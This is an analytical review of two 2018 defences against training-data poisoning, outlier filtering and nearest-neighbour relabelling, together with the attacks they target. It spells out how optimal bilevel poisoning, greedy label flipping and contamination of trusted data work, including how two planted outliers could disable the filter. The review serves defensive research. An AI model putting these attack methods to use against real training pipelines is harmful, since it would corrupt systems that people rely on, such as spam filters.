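# Outlier filtering and label sanitization against data poisoning: the two 2018 defences of Paudice and colleagues

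## What attacks were the two defences built to stop?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters examples in a machine-learning system's training set so that the resulting model performs worse or makes the errors the attacker wants. The attacker needs no access to the model itself.

If a spam filter retrains every week on the mail its users report, anyone who can get messages into that mail has some influence over what the filter learns. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam. They wrote spam full of ordinary words, in one version the 90,000 most common words from Usenet newsgroups. After training on these messages as spam, the filter treated everyday words as evidence of spam. When the attack messages made up 1% of the training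 set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack was conspicuous, though, because at 2% of the training set its messages contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined.

The outlier filter was built to stop what the literature calls the optimal attack, and the relabelling method was built to stop label flipping. Both defences rely on the fact that poisoned data that does a lot of damage often looks unusual. Andrea Paudice, Luis Muñoz-González, András György and Emil Lupu of Imperial College London posted *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* on arXiv in February 2018. It proposed discarding training points that lie far from trusted examples of their class. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, which Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu presented at Nemesis, a workshop on adversarial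 machine learning at ECML/PKDD 2018, proposed keeping every point but replacing suspicious labels with the most common label among the point's nearest neighbours.

### The optimal attack

Nelson's word-stuffing worked because of how SpamBayes scores words. In the optimal attack, which is more general, the attacker uses optimisation to compute the most damaging poisoning points.

The target in the 2018 papers is a binary linear classifier. Each example consists of a list of numbers $x$ (its features, such as which words an email contains) and a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$. The classifier multiplies the features by learned weights $w$, adds the results up (usually with a constant $b$), and answers with the sign of the total. Training means choosing the weights that minimise a loss, a measure of how badly the classifier fits the training examples. Paudice and colleagues write the attacker's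 problem like this:

$$S_p^* \in \arg\max_{S_p}\; O_L(S_{val}, w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w}\; O_L(S_{tr} \cup S_p,\, w)$$

Here $S_{tr}$ is the clean training set, $S_p$ is the set of $p$ poisoning points, and $O_L$ is the learner's loss. The attacker measures the damage on $S_{val}$, a separate clean validation set, and $w^*$ denotes the weights the defender ends up with. The right-hand part is ordinary training on data that include the poison, and the left-hand part is the attacker's choice of poison. This is a bilevel problem because one optimisation is nested inside the other. The attacker can influence $w^*$ only through the training data.

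Trying every possible position for a point would mean retraining the classifier each time, so the attacker climbs a gradient instead:

1. Copy a genuine example and give it the wrong label. From here on the label stays fixed and only the features move.
2. Train the classifier on the clean data plus the poison.
3. Work out which small movement of the point would raise the validation loss fastest.
4. Move the point that way. If it has left the permitted range of feature values, project it back to the nearest permitted position.
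5. Repeat until the loss stops rising noticeably.

Step 3 is the hard one, because the poisoning point does not appear in the validation loss at all. It matters only through the weights. By the chain rule, the attacker therefore needs to know how the trained weights respond when the point moves, and the implicit function theorem supplies the answer. At the trained weights, the slope of the training loss is zero. If the point $x_p$ moves a little, the slope is no longer quite zero, and the weights have to shift until it is. Writing that requirement down gives

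$$\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x_p} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 O_L}{\partial w\,\partial w^\top}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 O_L}{\partial x_p\,\partial w^\top}$$

The last factor measures how much the movement changes the slope. The matrix being inverted is the Hessian, which holds the curvature of the loss, and its inverse converts the change in slope into a shift of the weights. For example, if a learner just averages $n$ numbers by minimising $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (w - x_i)^2$, the curvature is $1$ and the change in slope is $-1/n$, so the formula gives $1/n$. This is correct, because raising one number by 1 raises the average by $1/n$.

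The formula requires a smooth enough loss and an invertible Hessian. Its computing time also grows with the cube of the number of weights, and its memory use with the square. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues avoided inverting the Hessian by running the training steps backwards to recover the gradient, which made it feasible to attack neural networks. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes later uses of bilevel optimisation for targeted attacks and for backdoors, in which a hidden trigger causes the error.

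An "optimal" attack aims to do the most harm possible, but it may fall short. As the position of a poisoning point varies, the validation loss has many peaks, even when the learner's own training problem has a single solution. Gradient ascent stops at the peak nearest its starting point, which may not be the highest. With several poisoning points, the usual procedure also moves one at a time while keeping the others fixed, so it can miss combinations that would do more harm. Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

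Local peaks can still be very damaging. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. The SVM was trained on 100 images to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. In the runs they show, adding one optimised image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The image began as a mislabelled digit, and most of the increase in error came from the gradient steps that then altered it. Biggio and colleagues also found that, for a linear SVM, an attacker can increase the loss without limit by moving the added point further out. They had to cap its distance from the data, and in a two-dimensional demonstration it moved straight to the corner of the permitted box.

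Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, applied the method to LASSO, a linear model that selects features as it learns by setting many weights to exactly zero. Paudice and colleagues later tested their filter on the same kind of classifier. LASSO had to detect malicious PDF files from counts of the keywords inside them. Adding 75 poisoned files to 300 clean ones raised its error from 2% to 20%. Its choice of features was close to random even when less than 5% of the training data was poisoned. The experimenters also capped each keyword count at 20, because otherwise an attacker could add keywords without limit.

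Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, gave the bilevel approach its most general form. Their attacker pulls the model toward weights chosen in advance, rather than causing as much error as possible, and is penalized for large changes to the data. In one experiment, the aim was to make a spam classifier ignore the word "credit". Paudice and colleagues group this work with the other optimal attacks and say that none of them restricts the poison beyond the permitted feature range. That description is fair for the SVM and LASSO attacks but too broad for Mei and Zhu, who included the penalty partly because an attacker may prefer small changes that escape detection.

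### Label flipping

Label flipping is a form of data poisoning in which the attacker changes the labels of training examples but not their features. Attackers often have only this much access. For example, paid annotators can influence labels but not features, and so can users whose feedback a system treats as ground truth.

Paudice and colleagues describe the label-flipping attack with a list $u$ of zeros and ones, one entry for each of the $m$ training examples. Exactly $p$ entries are ones, and these mark the labels to flip. The attacker looks for the list that maximises the average loss on a validation set after the defender has trained on the altered labels. The problem is still bilevel, but the gradient method no longer applies directly because a label can only be $+1$ or $-1$, whereas a feature can change by very small amounts.

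The attacker still has to choose which subset of labels to flip. There are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ ways to choose 20 labels out of 100, and scoring each one requires a separate training run. The attacker can't rank the examples once and flip the top 20, because the damage from one flip depends on which others accompany it. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, class the search as NP-hard for SVMs and offer several approximations. One treats the labels as continuous values, adjusts them by gradient ascent and rounds the results to valid labels. Paudice and colleagues used a greedy heuristic that flips one label at a time.

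There is at least one exception. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning (2026)* covers a type of SVM whose prediction for a test example, under strong enough regularisation, reduces to a sum with one term per training label. To overturn that prediction with provably the fewest flips, an attacker can sort the terms and flip the most influential labels first. The result applies to one prediction at a time, not to the error over a whole validation set.

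### What each side knows and holds

Both 2018 papers assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, who knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and its loss function. They differ in what the attacker may change and what the defender can trust.

| | Outlier filter | Label sanitization |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker knows | Training data, features, learning algorithm and its loss | The same |
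| Attacker can change | Adds new points, with any features in the permitted range and a label fixed at the start | Flips the labels of a set number of existing examples |
| Attacker wants | The highest possible loss on clean validation data | The same |
| Defender trusts | Checked examples of each class, used to build the outlier detectors | A checked validation set, used to choose the number of neighbours |

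The outlier filter depends more on trusted data than relabelling does, because it compares every new point with them. Relabelling takes its neighbours from the suspect training set and needs trusted examples only for tuning. In the experiments, the trusted set was as large as the training set, with 200 examples in each for the outlier filter's spam task and 100 in each for relabelling. Both papers describe the trusted set as small, which it might be relative to all the data a live system collects. The relabelling paper says the attacker has a validation set and cannot access the defender's, but it lists only one validation set of 100 points per experiment, so it is unclear whether the two were separate.

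The percentage of poison also means different things in different experiments. In the outlier-filter tests, 5% means 10 poisoned points added to 200 clean ones, so 20% means one poisoned point for every five clean ones. In Xiao's PDF task, 20% meant one for every four. In the label-flipping experiments, no points are added, and 20% means that 20 of the 100 training labels are wrong.

Paudice and colleagues admit in both papers that perfect knowledge is an unrealistic assumption, but defend it as a way of measuring the worst case. It may also give the attacker less of an advantage than it seems to. On the PDF task, Xiao and colleagues found that an attacker who built the poison from a separate sample of similar files did about as much damage as one who had the real training set.

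The more serious limit is that the attacker knows the learner in full but plans as though it had no defence. The optimal attack does not account for whether a point looks out of place, nor does the label-flipping attack account for whether a flipped example will disagree with its neighbours. The worst case in these papers is therefore the worst case for an undefended learner. An attacker who plans around the filter is harder to stop.

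### Earlier defences

Nelson and colleagues had proposed a defence, Reject On Negative Impact, along with their attack. To judge an email, it trains small filters with and without that email and compares their mistakes on 50 other messages, averaging over five random draws. If the email makes the filter clearly worse, it stays out of the training set. In a small preliminary test, this caught every word-stuffed message and wrongly rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against attacks aimed at one particular future email, because the damage did not show up on the messages used for the comparison. Paudice and colleagues object mainly to the amount of computation, since the method has to retrain for every example it checks. They add that it can overfit when there are few examples and many features.

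Feng, Xu and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Logistic Regression and Classification*, changed the learner instead. Their algorithm drops examples with very large feature values, then fits the model using a trimmed sum that limits the influence of any remaining outliers. They prove that, in the idealised noiseless case, the error in the learned weights stays within a meaningful bound even when about 36% of the examples are corrupt. But the user has to supply an upper limit on the number of outliers, which a defender rarely knows. Paudice and colleagues warn that a bad guess hurts performance, especially when there is no attack. They also say the method assumes outliers drawn independently from a single distribution, but this seems to be a misreading, since Feng and colleagues state that they make no assumptions about the outliers.

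The outlier filter requires neither retraining nor a guess about how much of the data is poisoned, but the defender has to find a set of examples that the attacker has not touched.

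## How does filtering outliers with trusted data work, and what did it achieve?

In tests by Paudice and colleagues, the outlier filter removed almost all the damage from the optimal attack on a spam task and most of it on a digit-recognition task. It did much less against flipped labels. A defender with as much trusted data as these tests provided might not have needed the filter.

### Why the poison stands out

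The classifier in these tests trains on squared error, so a poisoned point with features $x$ and label $y$ adds $(w \cdot x + b - y)^2$ to the training loss, which has no upper limit. If the attacker puts the label $-1$ on a point where the classifier's output is $+1$, the point adds 4. If the attacker moves it outward until the output is $+9$, it adds 100, and training will adjust the weights to reduce that loss, making the fit to genuine points worse. An attacker who can add only a few points gets the most effect from each by making $w \cdot x$ large, which usually means placing the point far from the real data.

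Paudice and colleagues illustrate this with a two-feature example in which each class is a round Gaussian cloud with a variance of 0.6 in each direction. The clouds are centred at $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, and the training set has 25 points from each. The attacker adds a single point, anywhere in the box $[-4, 4] \times [-4, 4]$. Gradient ascent moves the point outward until the edge of the box stops it, at least 2.5 units, or about 3.2 standard deviations, from the centre of either cloud. This one point shifts the decision boundary markedly.

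A group at Rowan University reached the same conclusion in the same month, in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Frederickson, Moore and colleagues, 2018). They reran Xiao's attack on LASSO with three datasets, mixed two attack points with 40 genuine ones, and ranked them all with four standard outlier detectors. Three of the detectors gave the attack points the highest scores on every dataset.

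### The filter

The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the trusted data by class.
2. Fit an outlier detector to each class. The detector gives any point $x$ an outlierness score $q(x)$.
3. Score the trusted points themselves, and set each class's threshold $t$ so that a chosen share of them, the retention percentile $\alpha$, score no higher than $t$.
4. When new data arrive, score each point with the detector for the class on its label. Discard the point if its score exceeds that class's threshold.
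5. Train the classifier on what remains.

Fitting a separate detector to each class helps catch mislabelled points. A spam message labelled "good" may lie in the middle of the other spam, so a detector fitted to all mail would not flag it. But the message may be far from the good mail, so a detector fitted to good mail alone could flag it.

As a small example, take one feature and five trusted positive examples at 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.6. Let the score be the distance to the nearest other trusted example. The five scores are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. With a retention percentile of 80%, the threshold is 0.4, since four of the five scores are no higher. Now four new points arrive with positive labels:

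| New point | Nearest trusted example | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.5 or 1.9 | 0.2 | Keep |
| 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 | Discard |
| 6.0 | 2.6 | 3.4 | Discard |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | Keep |

The point at 6.0 is the kind of poison the optimal attack produces. The point at 3.1 could easily be genuine, and a retention percentile of 100% (threshold 0.7) would have kept it. If the point at 0.7 is a negative example with a flipped label, the filter misses it at either setting.

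The example also shows that lowering the retention percentile $\alpha$ lowers the threshold, so the filter discards more poison but also more genuine data. Paudice and colleagues write that a small $\alpha$ makes the detection of poison less accurate, but their own definition implies the opposite.

They compared five ways of computing the score:

- **Distance to the fifth-nearest trusted point.** This uses every trusted example of the class.
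- **The same distance within a random sample.** For each new point, the defender draws 20 trusted examples and measures the distance to the fifth-nearest of those.
- **Distance to the nearest point in one sample of 20.** This comes from Sugiyama and Borgwardt (2013), in *Rapid Distance-Based Outlier Detection via Sampling*, who found to their surprise that it beat more elaborate methods on both speed and accuracy across many datasets.
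- **A linear one-class SVM.** It finds the flat boundary that separates the trusted points from the origin by the widest margin, and the score grows as a point falls further on the origin's side.
- **Local outlier factor.** It divides the density of data around a point's five nearest neighbours by the density around the point itself. A point in a sparse spot near a dense cluster gets a high score.

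Sampling saves time because the defender computes only 20 distances per new point, however large the trusted set is. Local outlier factor is the slowest of the five and the only one that estimates density.

### Results against the optimal attack

The spam task used Spambase, a public collection of emails, with 54 features that each recorded whether a given word or symbol appeared. Paudice and colleagues drew 200 emails for training, 200 for the trusted set and 400 for the attacker's validation set. They tested on the rest and repeated this over 10 random splits. The image task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, using 784 pixel values per image. It had 800 training images and 800 trusted images. At 20% poisoning, the attacker added 40 emails or 160 images.

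These are the average test errors with the retention percentile at 99%:

| Filter | Spambase, no poison | Spambase, 20% added | MNIST, no poison | MNIST, 20% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 0.195 | 0.037 | 0.391 |
| Fifth-nearest neighbour | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
| Fifth-nearest in a sample | 0.113 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.071 |
| Nearest in a sample | 0.113 | 0.116 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
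| One-class SVM | 0.114 | 0.137 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.041 | 0.079 |

On Spambase, the fifth-neighbour filter gave an error of 0.114 at every poisoning level from 0% to 20%, which is consistent with it catching every poisoned email. It also barely raised the error when there was no attack.

The MNIST results are more mixed. The filter prevented a collapse, but the error of 0.07 was still nearly twice the error on clean data. Most of that increase appeared at the lowest poisoning level, 5%, where the error was about 0.06 with the filter and 0.087 without it. With more poison, the error with the filter rose only slightly. The same filter gave an error of 0.039 on clean data, so some of the poison must have been getting through.

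The undefended figure of 0.391 probably overstates the danger. It varied a lot between splits (standard deviation 0.160), and Paudice and colleagues used the same value of $\lambda$, which controls how strongly LASSO shrinks its weights, at every poisoning level. A real defender would probably retune $\lambda$ as the data changed. Lupu's group later argued in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) that attacks which hold such settings fixed give an "overly pessimistic view" of how fragile a learner is. Their experiments used a different penalty from LASSO's, so we can't tell from them how much lower the 0.391 should be.

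Local outlier factor was the best filter on Spambase and the worst on MNIST. Paudice and colleagues attribute this to density being hard to estimate accurately with many features, which is plausible because MNIST has 784 features and only about 400 trusted images per class. The size of the reversal depends on the threshold, though. At a retention percentile of 99%, local outlier factor performed about as well as the one-class SVM. At the stricter 90%, its error with 20% poison was 0.155. A stricter threshold can't let in more poison, so the extra error presumably came from discarding too many genuine images, which gave the remaining poison more influence.

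### Label flipping, and the trade-off between damage and detectability

Paudice and colleagues then tried the filter on attacks that relabel existing examples. In random flipping, the attacker picks the examples by chance. In informed flipping, the attacker trains a classifier on the clean data and flips the labels that would give that classifier the largest squared errors. For both attacks, the filter used only the nearest-in-a-sample score, with the retention percentile at 99%.

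For comparison they ran a defence designed for wrong labels. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, assume that each label flips independently, with a probability that depends only on its class. If $\rho_{+1}$ and $\rho_{-1}$ are those probabilities, they replace the ordinary loss $\ell$ with

$$\tilde{\ell}(x, y) = \frac{(1 - \rho_{-y})\,\ell(x, y) - \rho_{y}\,\ell(x, -y)}{1 - \rho_{+1} - \rho_{-1}}$$

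Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label. Suppose a fifth of the labels in each class are flipped, and the classifier outputs exactly $+1$ for an example whose true label is $+1$. The squared loss is 0 with the correct label and 4 with the wrong one. The corrected loss is $-1.33$ if the label is intact and $5.33$ if it is flipped. Weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0, the same as the squared loss with the correct label.

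Both defences worked against informed flips on MNIST, but neither helped much on Spambase, although error rose more slowly with the filter. Random flips were even harder to detect. With 20% of the Spambase labels flipped at random, the filter lowered the error only from 0.180 to 0.149. Natarajan's loss did worse than no defence, even though it assumes random flips. This may be because the defender has to supply the flip probabilities, which Paudice and colleagues had to estimate by cross-validation on the corrupted labels.

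Flipped examples are hard for a distance filter to detect because they are real data. Informed flipping tends to pick examples deep inside their own class, which lie far from the class they are relabelled as. Random flipping also picks borderline examples, which resemble both classes. Spambase probably has more borderline examples, since even a classifier trained on clean data misclassifies 11% of its emails.

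Paudice and colleagues infer from these results that the more damage a poisoned point does to an undefended learner, the easier it is to spot. This trade-off can reverse the ranking of attacks, as it does on Spambase at 20% poisoning.

| Attack on Spambase | Error with no defence | Error with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal attack, 40 points added | 0.195 | 0.116 |
| Random flips, 40 labels changed | 0.180 | 0.149 |

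The optimal attack harms an undefended classifier more than random label flipping does, but random flipping, which takes no skill, does more harm once the data is filtered. The two attacks aren't fully comparable, because flipping 40 labels also removes 40 correct examples, while the optimal attack leaves all 200 in place. However, the gap after filtering is large enough that this difference is unlikely to explain all of it.

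Frederickson and colleagues measured the trade-off more directly on a toy problem with a distance filter. One unrestricted attack point cut accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. When the attacker had to keep the point close enough to the data to pass the filter, accuracy fell only to about 94%.

A cautious attacker can make up for weaker points by adding more of them. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict a number rather than a class. Their attack has an adjustable balance between doing damage and staying close to the clean model's predictions. As they gave more weight to stealth, the error of an undefended model fell, as expected. But most of the defences they tried then made the model worse than no defence, because they removed genuine points and kept the poison. DUTI, a defence that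 looks for the training examples that most affect the error on a small trusted set, worked well on three of the four datasets. Trusted data may therefore still help against stealthier attacks, at least when the attacker doesn't know which defence is in use.

### How much trusted data, and how clean?

Because the trusted set was as large as the training set, a defender could ignore the suspect data and train on the trusted set alone. Both sets were drawn at random from the same pool, so the error should be close to the error without poisoning, about 0.112 on Spambase and 0.037 on MNIST. With the filter, the error was 0.114 on Spambase and 0.07 on MNIST. Paudice and colleagues report no such run, so this is an inference from the reported set sizes, but it suggests that the filter was no better than this alternative on Spambase and worse on MNIST.

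The best reply is that the trusted data need checking only once. Paudice and colleagues have in mind systems that periodically retrain on fresh data. If a company checks 200 emails once and uses them to screen 200 new ones every week, it will have screened 10,400 after a year, and a classifier trained on those should beat one trained on the original 200. That seems right, but the experiments tested only one batch, which was no larger than the trusted set and came from the same distribution. Systems like this retrain because their data change, and Frederickson and colleagues point out that a strict distance filter treats genuine changes as outliers too. The company would therefore have to keep checking new examples to keep the filter current.

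A much smaller trusted set might also have been enough. The nearest-in-a-sample score compares each new point with at most 20 trusted examples of its class, and it matched the full fifth-neighbour search on MNIST. In *Little data is often enough for distance-based outlier detection*, Muhr and Affenzeller found across many tabular datasets that a tiny fraction of the data often works as well as all of it. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), Lupu's group used trusted data to tune regularisation instead of to filter, and again a small set was enough and a larger one didn't necessarily help. Setting the threshold takes more trusted data than computing the score, because with 20 examples the 99th percentile is just the highest score among them, so one unusual email would set it.

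Recent work on images needs far fewer checked examples. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cleaned CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, using only 22 checked images, two clean ones from each class and two known poisons. They first train a neural network on a different dataset to place similar images close together. They then score each suspect image by averaging over the 22 examples, counting poisons as 1 and clean images as 0 and giving more weight to more similar examples. They remove images that score 0.5 or more. On average this caught at least 480 of 500 poisons while removing no more than 2% of the training set, though a third to a half of the removed images were clean. Spreading the clean examples evenly over the classes mattered more than having many of them, and an uneven spread made the method remove several times as many clean images.

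SAGE doesn't show that the 2018 filter would work with 22 examples. SAGE has known poisons to compare against as well as clean data, and Han and colleagues tested it on attacks that make small changes to correctly labelled images. The figures above come from three attacks that each aim to cause an error on one chosen test image, and the other four attacks plant backdoors. SAGE does show how generous the 2018 allowance of trusted data was. Han and colleagues criticise an earlier defence as impractical for assuming that the defender has verified a fifth of the training data.

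All of this assumes that the trusted examples really are clean. Paudice and colleagues warn that an attacker who reaches the trusted set can poison the detector too, but they didn't test it. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, ran that kind of test on five other defences:

- One poisoned image among 100 trusted ones cut a poison detector's catch rate from 99.95% to 3.11%.
- Eight among 1,000 raised an attack's success rate from 12.58% to 81.82% against a method for removing backdoors.
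- A training method designed to tolerate wrong labels was much sturdier. With 20 mislabelled examples in a trusted set of 100, its accuracy fell from 91% to 82%.

Zeng and colleagues summarise this as a collapse with less than 1% contamination, and Han and colleagues repeat the claim for all five defences. The results don't support so broad a claim, because contamination ranged from 0.8% to 20%. Han and colleagues also did not test SAGE with a poisoned example among its clean ones.

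The 2018 filter's definition suggests that two poisoned examples among 100 trusted ones could be enough to disable it for a class. With a retention percentile of 99%, the threshold is the 99th-lowest of the 100 scores. If an attacker plants one extreme outlier, it ranks 100th and the threshold hardly moves. If the attacker plants two, the less extreme one ranks 99th and sets the threshold, so the filter accepts anything less extreme than that outlier.

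A person checking the data would have a fair chance of noticing points like these, which have the wrong label and lie far from the other points. Zeng and colleagues found that human inspectors were good at spotting poisoned points with changed labels, though they missed some. The inspectors did little better than chance when the attacker had altered only the features.

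## How does relabelling by nearest neighbours work, and what did it achieve?

Relabelling targets flipped labels, the attack that the outlier filter handled worst. Paudice and colleagues found that relabelling kept a linear classifier's error close to its level with clean labels, even when an attacker had flipped a fifth of the training labels. Other groups have since tested it on other data and against other attacks. They found that it usually helped when a tenth of the labels were wrong, but sometimes did worse than no defence when a quarter or more were wrong.

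### The greedy attack

The attacker has a fixed number of flips and uses them one at a time:

1. Flip one label, train the classifier on the altered data, record its loss on a validation set, and restore the label.
2. Do the same for every other label that is still intact.
3. Make the flip that produced the highest loss permanent.
4. Go back to step 1, and stop when the flips run out.

With 100 training examples, choosing the first flip takes 100 training runs, the second 99, and the twentieth 81, for a total of 1,810. This is far fewer than trying every possible set of 20 flips would take, but the number still grows quickly with the size of the training set. Flipping 20% of 10,000 labels would take about 18 million runs, which may be why the experiments used such small training sets.

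Paudice and colleagues call this attack optimal too, but like gradient ascent it can miss damaging combinations, because it never takes a flip back.

### The relabelling rule

The defender picks a number of neighbours $k$ and an agreement threshold $\eta$ between 0.5 and 1, then treats each training example as follows:

1. Find the $k$ other training examples closest to it.
2. Find the most common label among them, and the share of the $k$ neighbours that carry it.
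3. If that share is at least $\eta$, give the example that label. Otherwise leave its label alone.

The classifier then trains on all the examples, with their new labels.

The main experiment used a threshold of 0.5. With two classes, the most common label always has at least half the votes, so the condition in step 3 always holds and every example takes the majority label of its neighbours, whatever its original label. In effect, the linear classifier is trained on the labels a nearest-neighbour classifier would assign, including the wrong ones.

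For example, suppose that an example and its five nearest neighbours all truly belong to the positive class, and that the attacker has flipped each label independently with a probability of 20%. The defender counts the votes using the labels as they arrived. The example ends up with the wrong label only if at least three of its five neighbours have flipped labels, and the probability of that is

$$\binom{5}{3}\,0.2^3\,0.8^2 + \binom{5}{4}\,0.2^4\,0.8 + 0.2^5 \approx 0.058$$

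Relabelling therefore cuts the share of wrong labels from 20% to 5.8%. With 15 neighbours instead of five, it would fall to 0.4%.

The defence can also do damage. If three of the five neighbours have flipped labels, they outvote the other two, and an example that the attacker never touched gets the wrong label. A threshold of 0.8 would prevent this, because three votes out of five are no longer enough, but it would also leave more of the attacker's flips in place. In the same one-class region with $k = 5$, the shares of all labels work out like this:

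| Agreement threshold | Flips left in place | Genuine labels overturned | Wrong labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| 0.8 | 5.3% | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| 1.0 | 13.4% | 0.03% | 13.5% |

Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 leave the same number of wrong labels, but at 0.5 the defence itself has introduced most of them.

### Older versions of the rule

Cleaning data by a vote of neighbours is much older than the study of poisoning. Wilson (1972), in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, proposed deleting every example whose label disagrees with most of its neighbours, then classifying new cases by the nearest remaining example. For two bell-shaped classes four standard deviations apart, he calculated that with unlimited data, editing with three neighbours would bring the error to within about 10% of the lowest any classifier could achieve.

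A 1981 method by Koplowitz and Brown comes even closer to the 2018 rule. *Analysis of new techniques to obtain quality training sets* (Sánchez, Barandela and colleagues, 2003) describes it as relabelling an example if enough of its neighbours share a label, and discarding the example otherwise. The 2018 rule keeps the examples that this method would discard. With two classes, three neighbours and a required agreement of two, the rules are identical, because at least two of the three neighbours always share a label and so no example is discarded.

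Sánchez and colleagues used those settings to test a longer procedure, which repeated the relabelling until the data stopped changing and then applied Wilson's deletion. It raised the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier by 1 to 12 percentage points on four two-class datasets. Those datasets contained ordinary errors and overlapping classes, with no attacker involved. The new question in 2018 was whether a vote of neighbours still works when an attacker chooses the wrong labels to do as much harm as possible.

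### Results on three datasets

Paudice and colleagues used three two-class tasks: separating malignant from benign tumours in BreastCancer, 1s from 7s in MNIST, and spam from legitimate email in Spambase. For each task, they drew 10 random splits with 100 training examples and 100 trusted validation examples, and tested on the rest. They trained the linear classifier with the hinge loss, which is zero for an example on the correct side of the boundary by at least a set margin and otherwise grows in proportion to how far the example falls short of that margin. The defender chose $k$ by performance on the validation set.

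With 20 of the 100 labels flipped and no defence, the error grew by a factor of 2.8 on BreastCancer, 6.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on Spambase. With relabelling, it stayed near the clean level on all three, although it rose slightly on MNIST. The defence also slightly reduced accuracy when there was no attack, presumably because it changed some genuine labels where the classes overlap.

These results look much better than the outlier filter's results on flipped labels, but the two papers used different attacks, losses and training-set sizes, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

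Larger values of $k$ worked better when there was a lot of poison, and smaller values when there was little. This fits the worked example, where increasing $k$ from five to 15 removed most of the remaining errors. But a larger neighbourhood is more likely to include points from the other class. In a training set of 100, 15 neighbours are nearly a third of a typical class. Raising the agreement threshold made the defence less effective because the defence then changed fewer labels.

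### The two assumptions

Paudice and colleagues give two reasons to expect the method to work. Harmful flips tend to lie far from the decision boundary, where nearly all of a point's neighbours belong to its true class. Where the classes overlap, mistaken relabelling should affect both classes about equally, so it shouldn't move the boundary much.

The evidence for the first assumption is mixed. Abrishami, Dadkhah and colleagues, in *Classification and Analysis of Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks in IoT*, flipped labels in a dataset of network traffic from internet-connected devices and trained SVMs on it. With a linear SVM, flipping the 20% of examples nearest the boundary cut accuracy from 98% to 82%, and flipping the 20% farthest from it cut accuracy to 76%. With an SVM that can draw curved boundaries, the figures were 81% and 80%. Distant flips did more harm in both cases, but by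 only one percentage point in the second. By contrast, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, argue that for SVMs, flips far from the boundary are easy to spot, and an attacker does more harm by flipping the support vectors, which are the examples that determine the boundary's position.

The hinge loss partly supports each view. A correctly labelled example far from the boundary has zero loss, so it has no effect on the weights until its label is flipped. An example close to the boundary already moves the weights in the right direction, so flipping its label reverses its effect, which is twice as large a change as going from no effect to a harmful one. But the size of the effect also depends on the example's feature values, which may be larger farther from the boundary, so which kind of flip does more harm depends on the data.

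The second assumption fails when one class is much smaller than the other. In another test, Abrishami and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels at random and applied the relabelling rule with 10 neighbours. Their dataset had 20,000 records, of which only 477 were benign and the rest were attacks on devices. They counted the mistakes that remained, averaged over five rounds:

| | Attack records | Benign records |
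|---|---|---|
| Genuine labels overturned | 384 | 30 |
| Flips left in place | 123 | 9 |

Abrishami and colleagues conclude that the method is weak against random label flips, and they show an attack record that lost its correct label because seven of its 10 neighbours had flipped labels. Their own counts are more favourable to the defence. If those counts cover the whole dataset, relabelling reduced the number of wrong labels from about 6,000 to about 550. They report no classifier accuracy after relabelling, so it isn't clear how much the remaining errors mattered.

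The rule did worse on the benign class, though, overturning about 9% of its unflipped labels, against about 3% for the attack records. Afterwards, more than half of the records labelled benign were really attacks, because even a small error rate among 19,500 attack records produces more mistakes than there are benign records. Sánchez and colleagues had warned in 2003 that accuracy can suffer when one class heavily outnumbers another, especially for the smaller class.

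The vote also relies on flipped examples not being each other's neighbours. Paudice and colleagues recognise this limit. They leave to future work attackers who coordinate their poisoned points, and attackers who accept less damage in order to be harder to detect.

### The rule as a benchmark for FLORAL

Bal and colleagues ran the broadest later test, using both halves of the 2018 paper, the greedy attack and the relabelling defence, as benchmarks for their own method, FLORAL. FLORAL trains an SVM while attacking it. In each round, it ranks the training examples by their influence on the boundary, flips the labels of a random selection of the most influential, and adjusts the model by one gradient step on the altered data. This is meant to make the model depend less on any single label. On the Moon dataset, FLORAL also corrected 25–35% of the labels that were wrong at the start.

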